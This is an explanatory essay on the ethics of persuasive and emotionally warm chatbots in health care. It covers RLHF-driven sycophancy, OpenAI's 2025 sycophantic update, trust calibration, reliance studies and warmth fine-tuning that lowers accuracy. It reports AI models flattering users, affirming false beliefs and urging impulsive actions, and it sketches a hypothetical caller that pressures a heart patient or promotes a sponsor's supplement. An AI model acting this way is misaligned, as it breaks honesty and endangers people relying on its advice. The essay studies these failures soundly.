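# The ethics of persuasive and emotionally responsive AI in health and other settings where people may trust it too much

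## What these systems do and where people rely on them

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a language model, an AI system that learns from text and produces its replies a fragment at a time. People ask chatbots for medical advice and turn to them when they are upset. People also receive calls and messages from chatbots meant to change what they do, such as getting them to take a medicine or book a scan. The ethical questions are how these systems may affect a person's beliefs, feelings and choices, and what the companies and hospitals behind them owe that person. Much of the difficulty arises because the replies are fluent and often sound caring whether or not they are correct, so a person may trust them more than their accuracy, or the interests behind them, would justify.

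People confided in programs long before any program could answer a medical question. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each typed sentence for keywords and used simple rules to turn the sentence into a reply, so a remark about the user's mother might prompt a question about the user's family. It had no medical knowledge. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. This is one man's recollection, and nobody measured anything. Still, it shows that people can confide in a program with no competence, so confiding in today's chatbots is no evidence that the chatbots are competent.

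### How developers build a model and adjust it

The company that builds the model (the developer) starts with an enormous amount of text. It trains a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next fragment of text from the fragments before it. After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any text, including false text, because it was trained to predict text.

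Further training turns the base model into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses to a prompt, and the company scores them against a set of reward signals and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

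People cannot score millions of replies by hand, so developers commonly train a second model, called the reward model, to score them. Human raters pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give a higher score to the reply that people would pick. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Ratings of this kind favour replies that please. A rater who is not a cardiologist cannot easily check a claim about a heart drug, but can tell at once whether a reply is clear, friendly and supportive of the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a rater may favour the more supportive reply without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's misconception and so prefer the reply that repeats it. Training on either preference makes the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely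 to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

Shapira and colleagues also worked out what training does with such a lean. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how hard the training pushes, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model has only two possible replies, one that agrees and one that corrects. Then:

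odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting))

If the two replies start out equally likely and agreeing scores one point higher, agreement rises from 50% to 73% at β = 1, and to 88% at β = 2. If correcting scores higher, agreement falls. A model that would have agreed only 1% of the time rises to just under 3% at β = 1. A small difference in ratings can therefore change behaviour a lot, mainly on questions where both replies were about equally likely to begin with.

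To see how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, Shapira and colleagues added such beliefs to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the correcting replies scored higher for the rest.

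Researchers dispute how far human raters' preferences are to blame for AI systems agreeing too readily with users. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies in three large collections of human ratings by how far each reply validated the user, and separately judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew its raters from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three collections. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreeable replies is weak and often largest where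 agreement is appropriate.

One of their own figures is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader marked as invalid, the margin reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was slightly negative in Community Alignment. Whether people prefer flattery evidently depends on who is rating and what the task asks of them. But users bring quarrels and grievances to companion apps, and on those subjects the preference can be large.

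Models trained with automated raters can also agree too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against an automated judge. Inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the judge's scoring instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. The effect is modest, and the team had picked values likely to show it.

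In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made it more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Its training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it based on their reaction. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

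### How a deployer gives a chatbot a goal

A hospital, insurer or app company often deploys a developer's model to users. The deployer writes instructions in ordinary prose, which the model receives before the user's first message and which the user normally never sees. A hospital might write that the system is phoning patients who have recently gone home, that it should ask about symptoms and encourage them to keep taking their medicines, and that it must pass any report of chest pain to a nurse. These instructions give the chatbot a goal, in the limited sense that its replies steer towards an outcome that someone other than the patient chose. An instruction to mention a business partner's vitamin supplement would work in the same way.

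OpenAI gives each instruction an authority level in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and trains its models to follow the higher level when instructions conflict. Some rules bind everyone, while others are defaults that can be changed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, in the October 2026 version, deployers (the businesses that build on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI calls "developers") direct applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the boundaries set by OpenAI and the deployer. So if a hospital's instructions conflict with a patient's wishes, the model will ordinarily follow the hospital's instructions unless one of OpenAI's rules protects the patient.

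### Informing, comforting and persuading

Calling a chatbot "good with patients" can conflate informing, comforting and persuading, which are largely separate abilities. Informing someone means giving them true, relevant content they can understand, and it succeeds if they end up better informed. Comforting someone means easing their distress, and it succeeds if they feel better, both at the time and later. Persuading someone means trying to change their beliefs or behaviour by communicating, and it succeeds if they believe or do something different.

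A chatbot can inform, comfort or persuade someone without doing the other two. Telling a frightened woman that the lump in her breast is certainly harmless will comfort her but misinform her. An accurate list of drug interactions informs people without comforting them. A false warning that an insurer will cancel a patient's cover may be very persuasive. These abilities also affect one another. A person who feels understood may assume the chatbot is knowledgeable, and users often trust wrong answers. Training a model to sound warm can also make it less accurate.

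Basic RLHF does not train these abilities separately. A rater choosing the better of two replies judges each reply as a whole, so the reward model has no direct way to learn whether the rater preferred that reply for its facts or its kindness.

### Where people rely on them

Many adults in the United States now ask consumer chatbots about their symptoms. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, with 29% asking about physical health and 16% about mental health. Doctors and other professionals (80%) and search engines (68%) were still far more common sources. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June use chatbots for at least one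 of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. General use has also grown quickly. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults used chatbots in June 2026, while 33% had ever used one in August 2024.

People use AI for health mainly because it is fast. In KFF's poll, 65% of those who had used it this way said getting information quickly was a major reason. The cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for 19%, and for 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Users who cite cost may get no advice at all without the chatbot, which matters when judging whether it does harm.

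Many users also don't consult a professional after asking a chatbot about their health. A KFF poll found that 58% of those who asked about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, while only 42% of those who asked about mental health followed up with a professional. Among people who had used AI for physical health advice, 69% trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who had not. The poll cannot show whether using AI increases trust or whether people who already trust it are more likely to use it.

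Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan, asks ChatGPT rather than her doctor about symptoms from her weight-loss injections, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News (2026). *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by a Florida man who alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a pulmonary embolism nearly killed him. In another suit, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after tapering off her medication, alleges that the chatbot's advice was dangerous and inaccurate. These allegations don't show how common such harm is.

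Automated hospital calls differ from chatbots in that the hospital starts the conversation. Hospitals have long used recorded messages for reminders, but a language model combined with speech recognition and a synthetic voice can also answer what the patient says. According to Kikuchi and colleagues, 17% of Americans aged 65 and over use chatbots for health, compared with 44% of those under 30. These calls will therefore often reach people who would never have consulted a chatbot and have had little practice in judging one.

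Therapy and companion apps are designed to comfort people, who also use general chatbots for comfort. In KFF's poll, 9% of adults had talked through personal mental health concerns with an AI tool as they might with a companion. Use of AI for mental health advice was highest among adults under 30 (28%) and the uninsured (30%). Daily Baltic's *Patients trust AI health advice but expect doctors to take responsibility* (2026) reports that 27–31% of American and British adults use chatbots as emotional companions, but it names no survey, so KFF's figure is safer to rely on. Some of these users are in serious danger. In *AI in Psychotherapy*, Neacșu (2026) cites OpenAI's October 2025 statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the roughly 900 million weekly users that Neacșu reports, that would be more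 than a million people.

Neacșu also lists banking and finance assistants among the everyday uses of conversational AI. Financial advice resembles medical advice in that customers often cannot check it until it is too late, and the deployer may earn more from one choice than from another. Public information is a looser category that includes questions about vaccines, benefits or voting. In its general survey of Americans and AI, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that searching for information is among the most common uses of chatbots. Many people also receive AI answers without asking for them, because search engines now place AI summaries above their results.

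People who are willing to ask a chatbot at home are not necessarily comfortable with AI in the clinic. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults are uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% are comfortable. Acceptance depends on how AI is used. As a translator for patients, 78% would accept it, most of them with a human check, but only 5% would let it decide insurance claims alone. In the online summary of the same survey, Pasquini (2026) reports that 47% expect AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while 10% expect AI to improve it.

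People who ask a chatbot about a rash choose to use AI, but patients may not know when their provider uses it. Kikuchi (2026) found in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% think it extremely or very important that a provider tells them. Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* reports that 46% are unsure whether anyone has used AI in their care.

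### A hypothetical case: the heart-failure call

A 70-year-old man has been home for five days after a hospital stay for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the legs and lungs. He takes a diuretic, a tablet that makes the kidneys pass more salt and water. The hospital's AI system calls to ask how he is. Its instructions are to keep patients on their medicines. He says the tablet gets him up three times a night and he plans to stop taking it.

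If he stops taking the tablet, the fluid may return and put him back in hospital. But his complaint is serious, because he is exhausted and could fall in the dark. The remedy may be easy. A nurse would probably ask what time he takes the tablet and whether an earlier dose would let him sleep. He is also a competent adult, free to refuse treatment.

The caller could inform him by explaining what the tablet does, describing the signs of returning fluid, and offering to put him through to a nurse about the timing. It could comfort him by saying that getting up three times a night would wear anyone down. It could press him by returning to the subject each time he tries to leave it and bringing up the granddaughter whose wedding he mentioned earlier in the call. Or it could recommend a sleep supplement from a company that sponsors the calling service. It could do all of this in the same pleasant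 voice, perhaps within a minute, and he cannot see its instructions. He may not know that he is talking to a machine, and he may never have agreed to the call.

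## When trust in an AI system is too high

Many philosophers distinguish reliance, which is merely counting on a performance, from trust, which also involves expecting goodwill. The man on the heart-failure call could act on what the caller tells him about his tablet simply because such information is usually correct. He could also assume that the caller is on his side. If the caller gets a fact about diuretics wrong, he has misjudged its competence, but if it steers him towards a sponsor's supplement, he will probably feel used.

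### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), an essay that started much of the modern philosophical work on trust. On her account, to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill towards you, leaving them able to harm something you care about in the belief that they won't. Her example of mere reliance is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he slept in one day, they might be disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he didn't keep his habits for their sake.

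Trust is more than expecting goodwill, however. Richard Holton pointed out in "Deciding to Trust, Deciding to Believe" (1994) that a confidence trickster relies on his victims' goodwill without trusting them. Holton proposes that trusting people means relying on them while being ready to feel betrayed if they let you down.

Both accounts make it doubtful that anyone can trust a machine. Mark Ryan argues in "In AI We Trust" (2020) that people can only rely on an AI system, not trust it, because it has no feelings towards the user and cannot be held responsible for what it does. He adds that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. C. Thi Nguyen argues in "Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude" (2022) that people can trust objects, because to trust something is to stop questioning it. A climber trusts a rope in this sense, and people can feel betrayed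 by an object they had stopped checking.

Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "trust", but each side identifies a real risk. A person who has stopped questioning a chatbot's answers is exposed to its errors. Even if a chatbot cannot have goodwill, the hospital or company that wrote its instructions can have or lack it. A patient can therefore misjudge how accurate the answers are, whose interests they serve, or both.

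Baier also offered a test of whether a trusting relationship is morally sound. Roughly, the relationship should survive each side learning what the other is relying on. Suppose the man trusts the caller because he thinks its only purpose is his health, and the hospital counts on that belief to sell supplements. Learning this would end his trust, so the arrangement fails the test even if every medical fact he heard was true.

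### Calibrated trust

John Lee and Katrina See's "Trust in Automation" (2004) gives the standard engineering account of trust in equipment such as autopilots. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. It is over-trust when it exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short of them.

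A person's trust can match a system's reliability on average and still be too high or too low for particular tasks. Lee and See also consider resolution, which is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and occasions. Suppose a chatbot is right 98% of the time when it explains what a drug does and 70% of the time when it advises whether a particular patient can stop taking it. A user who asks both kinds of question equally often and has 84% confidence in every answer is right about the average, but too doubtful of the explanations and much too confident in the advice about stopping.

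People can base their trust in a machine on its past performance, on how it works, or on the purpose its designers had in building it. Trust based on purpose relies on goodwill, as in Baier's account, but the goodwill is that of the designers. Chatbot users usually have poor evidence on all three. Many never find out whether an answer was right, few could understand how a language model works, and the deployer's instructions are normally hidden. Users therefore have to judge a reply by how it reads, including how warm it sounds.

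### Over-reliance, under-reliance and harm

Trust is an attitude, and researchers can observe it only indirectly. What people do with advice is easier to count, using two rates:

over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

A hypothetical system answers 100 questions and gets 85 right. Its user follows 12 of the 15 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 80%, and does not follow 5 of the 85 right ones, an under-reliance rate of about 6%. If the same person then uses a better system, which gets 95 right, and follows all 5 of its wrong answers, over-reliance rises to 100%, even though the number of wrong answers followed falls from 12 to 5.

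The over-reliance rate rises because its denominator, the number of wrong answers, has shrunk. A hospital that chose between the systems on this rate alone would pick the one that led its patients into more mistakes. But counting mistakes can also mislead. If a person found the better system so useful that they asked it 300 questions instead of 100, they would follow 15 wrong answers at the same error rate, more than before. The remaining errors might also be the most dangerous.

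An over-reliance rate of 100% can result from a sensible policy. Suppose the user cannot tell the better system's right answers from its wrong ones, and would be right less than 95% of the time alone. If the user rejected ten answers at random, nine or ten of them would be correct. The user's best choice is then to follow every answer, including the wrong ones. Urging such a user to be more sceptical would do little good. They need some sign of which answers are doubtful, such as a warning from the system or a second opinion, and the developer and deployer are better placed to provide one.

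### Whether people can tell good answers from bad

An early study suggests that readers get few such signs from the text itself. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the team classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. In three experiments, it then showed about 300 people ten question-and-answer pairs each.

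In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. Their guesses were right about half the time, no better than chance, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Another group rated the answers without knowing who wrote them. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, accurate AI answers averaged 4.26, inaccurate ones 4.06 and doctors' answers 3.85. Participants judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, and 87% of the inaccurate ones. The differences between inaccurate AI answers and doctors' answers were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that people preferred bad AI advice to a doctor's. Comparing the two sets of AI answers is more informative, because physicians rated the accurate ones much higher than the inaccurate ones, while participants' trust in them differed by only 0.2 points.

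The paper's title claims more than this. The raters did not know that an AI had written any of the answers, so they were trusting the text rather than a machine. They were also imagining themselves as patients, with nothing at stake. The accuracy labels are also questionable. When Shekar and colleagues asked other physicians to rate the AI and HealthTap answers without knowing the source, the accuracy ratings did not differ significantly. Physicians who did know the source gave the AI answers lower ratings, so the label "low accuracy" may have been too harsh for some of those answers.

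A survey of what people do with advice is less alarming. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 adults in several countries which online sources they had used for health information in the past year. Of the 63 who had used chatbots, 48.4% said they had followed the advice, compared with 63.2% for search engines, 65% for health websites and 50% for social media. Yet the typical trust rating was 4 out of 5 for every source, so people can evidently report equal trust in two sources and act on one of them less often.

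That caution had limits, because only 19.4% of the chatbot users had cross-checked what they read, compared with 49.5% of search-engine users. With only 63 people in the sample, the true share who followed chatbot advice could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 61%. Yun and Bickmore collected the answers in May 2024, when chatbots were less familiar than they are now. They did not ask whether the advice was right, so the survey measures reliance but not over-reliance.

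A larger survey of 2,002 American adults, reported in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, may help explain why trust and use might diverge. Respondents found language models less useful and less relevant than search engines, but more human and less biased. In Baier's terms, they rated chatbots lower on performance but higher on something closer to goodwill.

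### Right answers that users leave out

The best-designed test of ordinary people using chatbots for medical decisions found a problem other than over-trust. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

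The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

When given the full scenario and tested without human users, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

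Some of the loss occurred because users gave the model incomplete information. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message left out important details in 16. A doctor would have asked for the missing details, but users supplied them later in only seven of those 16 conversations. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

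Users also left out relevant conditions that the models had suggested. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the trial, named a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations. Since its users listed one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, they must have left out every relevant condition in at least 47% of the conversations where GPT-4o had named one. By the definition above, that is heavy under-reliance. Across the three models, a conversation mentioned 2.21 conditions on average, and only 34% of those were right. The users' final lists were 38.7% right, barely better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Like Shekar's readers, they had difficulty telling good answers from bad, and here that difficulty, rather than stubbornness, led them to drop good advice.

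The trial ran from August to October 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were already old when the results appeared. Current models know far more medicine. A better model would choose the right action more than 56.3% of the time, which was the limit in this trial even for users who followed the advice perfectly. It might also ask better questions. But the trial gives reason to doubt that it would get people to describe their symptoms fully and keep the right suggestion, because the models' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them.

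Experts can also get less from a good AI system by trusting it too little. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 American physicians written cases like those a family doctor might send to a specialist for advice. Each physician worked through some cases without AI, some with GPT-5.4, a much newer OpenAI model, and some with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans modestly. But many used it little, averaging 1.8 exchanges per case where they used it at all, and they often omitted appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Adding all its suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or the model achieved.

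### Harm from what an answer omits

The physicians' trial was one part of NOHARM, a test of how often AI recommendations could seriously hurt a patient. Wu and colleagues built it from 100 cases based on real requests for specialist advice at Stanford Health Care. For each case they listed many actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, and three physicians rated the benefit or harm of each one. A recommendation could fail by including a harmful action or omitting a needed one, and an error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so.

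Following the advice as written could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Products that look up medical literature before answering did better than general-purpose models. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

The two rates do not account for omissions. Over-reliance counts wrong advice that a user follows. If a chatbot gives five correct recommendations but leaves out a sixth, vital one, a user who treats the list as complete has made a mistake without following any wrong advice. Patients will struggle to notice this kind of error because, although they can look up a drug the chatbot has named, they will not think to look up a test it never mentioned.

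The figures measure potential harm in written cases, not injuries to patients. The automated grader often scored an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor might not treat as part of the question. These points suggest that 24.6% overstates the danger of the worst system. But clinicians had already assembled the relevant facts for these cases, and Bean's participants show how much can be left out when patients supply the facts themselves.

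Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who never recommended anything. This could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, more than with any system they tested. So a patient who would otherwise do nothing may be safer following a flawed system. This makes it hard to judge how much trust is too much without knowing what the person would do instead.

### When the system is better than the alternative

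By late 2026, the alternative to relying on an AI system could be a doctor. In October, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. Earlier medical systems mostly received all the findings at once, but MAI-DxO starts with little information. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as results come in. On more than 300 very difficult published cases, it reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

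These margins are large and don't depend on old models or easy questions. However, the physicians were generalists, and a hospital would normally bring in specialists for cases as obscure as those in the harder set. The study was also a simulation and, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), did not establish what would happen to patients. Because it used case files, it didn't test what happens when patients forget symptoms or play them down. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people had. Their scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

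Evidence from real patients' records supports Microsoft's result. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which included cases already treated in the hospital's emergency department. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed the doctors. It is no longer safe to assume that a person who prefers an AI diagnosis to a general physician's trusts AI too much, at least when a clinician has gathered the facts.

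How accurate an answer needs to be depends on what is at stake. Let H be the cost of following the answer if it is wrong, B the cost of rejecting it if it is right, and p the probability that it is right. Following it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × B. Following is therefore the better bet when:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

Suppose a chatbot tells the man with heart failure that he can safely stop taking his tablet. If stopping it wrongly would be nineteen times as bad as continuing it needlessly, he should act on the answer only if it is more than 95% likely to be right. If he asks which of two meals to take the tablet with, and a mistake either way would be about equally bad, he can act on any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. Trusting every answer to the same degree, whether high or low, would therefore serve him badly.

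B also depends on what else the person can do. Someone who can ring a nurse within the hour loses little by setting a chatbot's answer aside, so B is small and the bar for relying on it is high. Someone who has no doctor and cannot afford one may lose a great deal, which lowers the bar. People who ask an AI because they cannot afford a doctor may therefore be right to rely on it more than wealthier users do, but they are also less likely to have a professional who would catch its mistakes.

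The formula depends on the probability that this particular answer is right, and a published average is a poor guide to that. In NOHARM, every model did worse when the researchers changed case details that should not have affected the advice. A patient cannot know whether an irrelevant remark has made the next answer less reliable.

An accurate AI system may still serve interests other than the user's. If a system that phones a man about his heart failure has been right about his medication, symptoms and diet, he has good reason to rely on what it says about the condition. But that record doesn't show that it is acting for his benefit when it then mentions a supplement. A long run of correct answers may even make him less likely to ask who benefits.

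## How warmth and agreement affect accuracy and dependence

A patient who cannot check a chatbot's answer may judge it by how it sounds, and many developers now train their chatbots to sound kind. This training can make a model agree with false statements, although a kind reply can still be accurate. Some users also find it hard to give up a chatbot that is always kind and available.

### Warmth and sycophancy

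*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as how much its replies lead users to infer good intent, friendliness and sociability. This definition concerns the impression a reply makes, so it applies whether or not the model feels anything. Sycophancy depends on what a reply endorses, whatever its tone.

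Suppose the man with heart failure says he's sure he no longer needs his tablet because his ankles look fine. A warm and accurate caller would sympathise about the broken nights, explain that his ankles may look fine because the tablet is working, and offer to ask a nurse about an earlier dose. A warm and sycophantic caller would tell him that he knows his own body best. A cold caller could also be accurate or sycophantic, curtly telling him to keep taking the tablet or curtly agreeing that he doesn't need it if there's no swelling.

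A reply can be sycophantic without endorsing any factual claim. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI replies that they did what was right for them, it disagrees with the user but still flatters them.

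### How training for warmth can produce agreement

Developers can make a model warmer by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. They collect conversations, rewrite the replies in a warmer style, and train the model to produce similar replies. The rewriting is supposed to keep the facts unchanged, so it is not obvious why the model would become less accurate.

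The most likely explanation is that the model had already learned to associate warmth with agreement from human writing. People who want to seem warm often soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other, so friendly wording and agreement tend to occur together. Training a model to use friendlier wording may therefore also make it more likely to agree.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a geometric version of this idea. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which researchers can treat as points in a space, and a trait such as warmth may correspond to a direction in that space. If training moves the model a distance d in the direction of warmth, and θ is the angle between that direction and the direction of compliance with harmful requests, then:

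shift towards compliance = d × cos θ

If the directions for warmth and compliance are 60° apart, half of each step towards warmth is also a step towards compliance, while at a right angle warmth can increase without affecting compliance. In the experiments, fine-tuning on a persona low in agreeableness made every model's replies warmer and improved safety, which suggests that developers can train the two traits separately. The evidence about the angles is weaker, because the directions overlapped less than after ordinary warmth training in only three of the four models.

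Training on human ratings, described earlier, is a second way that models come to agree with users more. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no number of ratings can fix this, because a choice between two replies does not show why the rater made it. That is too pessimistic about training as a whole, because a developer can add a constraint that does not come from the ratings. Shapira and colleagues worked out one that requires the model to agree with users no more than it did before this training. Among the possible models that meet this constraint, the developer picks the one whose replies are statistically closest to those of the normally trained model.

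### The warmth experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues directly tested the effect of training models to be warmer, in a study published in *Nature* in April 2026. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations more warmly without changing their meaning or accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

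The researchers gave the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They also added remarks to the questions, such as a statement that the user felt sad or a false belief about the answer. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* reports more than 400,000 responses in total.

On plain questions, the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, and warmth training raised the chance of an error by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on the medical questions, or about 43 more wrong answers in every 500. It varied with what else the user wrote:

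| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the top of that range is far above all of these averages and presumably reflects the worst combinations of model and question. Even the averages are large for a change of tone. Warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. When a user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, an original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin in 1945. Its warm version proposed to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and wrote that declassified documents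 supported the claim that he had escaped.

The effect of sadness matters most for health. Users' sadness widened the accuracy gap between warm and original models by 60%, while anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no significant difference. The warm models therefore lost the most accuracy with sad users, who might seem to need warmth most.

Ibrahim and colleagues then looked for other explanations. The warm models' replies were shorter, and shorter replies contain more errors, but allowing for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only the standard tests would therefore have noticed almost nothing wrong.

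As the most important check, the researchers trained "cold" versions of three of the five models by fine-tuning them on the same conversations, rewritten in a direct, concise and neutral style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Since the warm and cold models learned from the same conversations, the difference in their error rates must come from the style of the rewriting.

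The experiment does not show how much accuracy any commercial chatbot has lost. Large developers train for many qualities at once, including accuracy, and can correct side effects before release. Models that were told to be warm in their written instructions, rather than retrained, had smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy. Messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may also be rare. But a small company building a companion app may well use a simple method like the experiment's, on far more intimate conversations.

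### Whether warmth is to blame

The cold models don't rule out the possibility that retraining reduces accuracy whatever the tone. Cold replies also differ from ordinary ones, and their direct, concise style might offset the loss. To test this, a researcher needs to fine-tune a model on the same conversations without rewriting them.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, did this with three small models and a larger collection of 15,870 conversations. The untouched conversations did about as much harm as the warm ones. Llama's score on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either version. DeepSeek's score on medical questions fell from 68% to 58% with the untouched conversations and 59% with the warm ones. They conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests.

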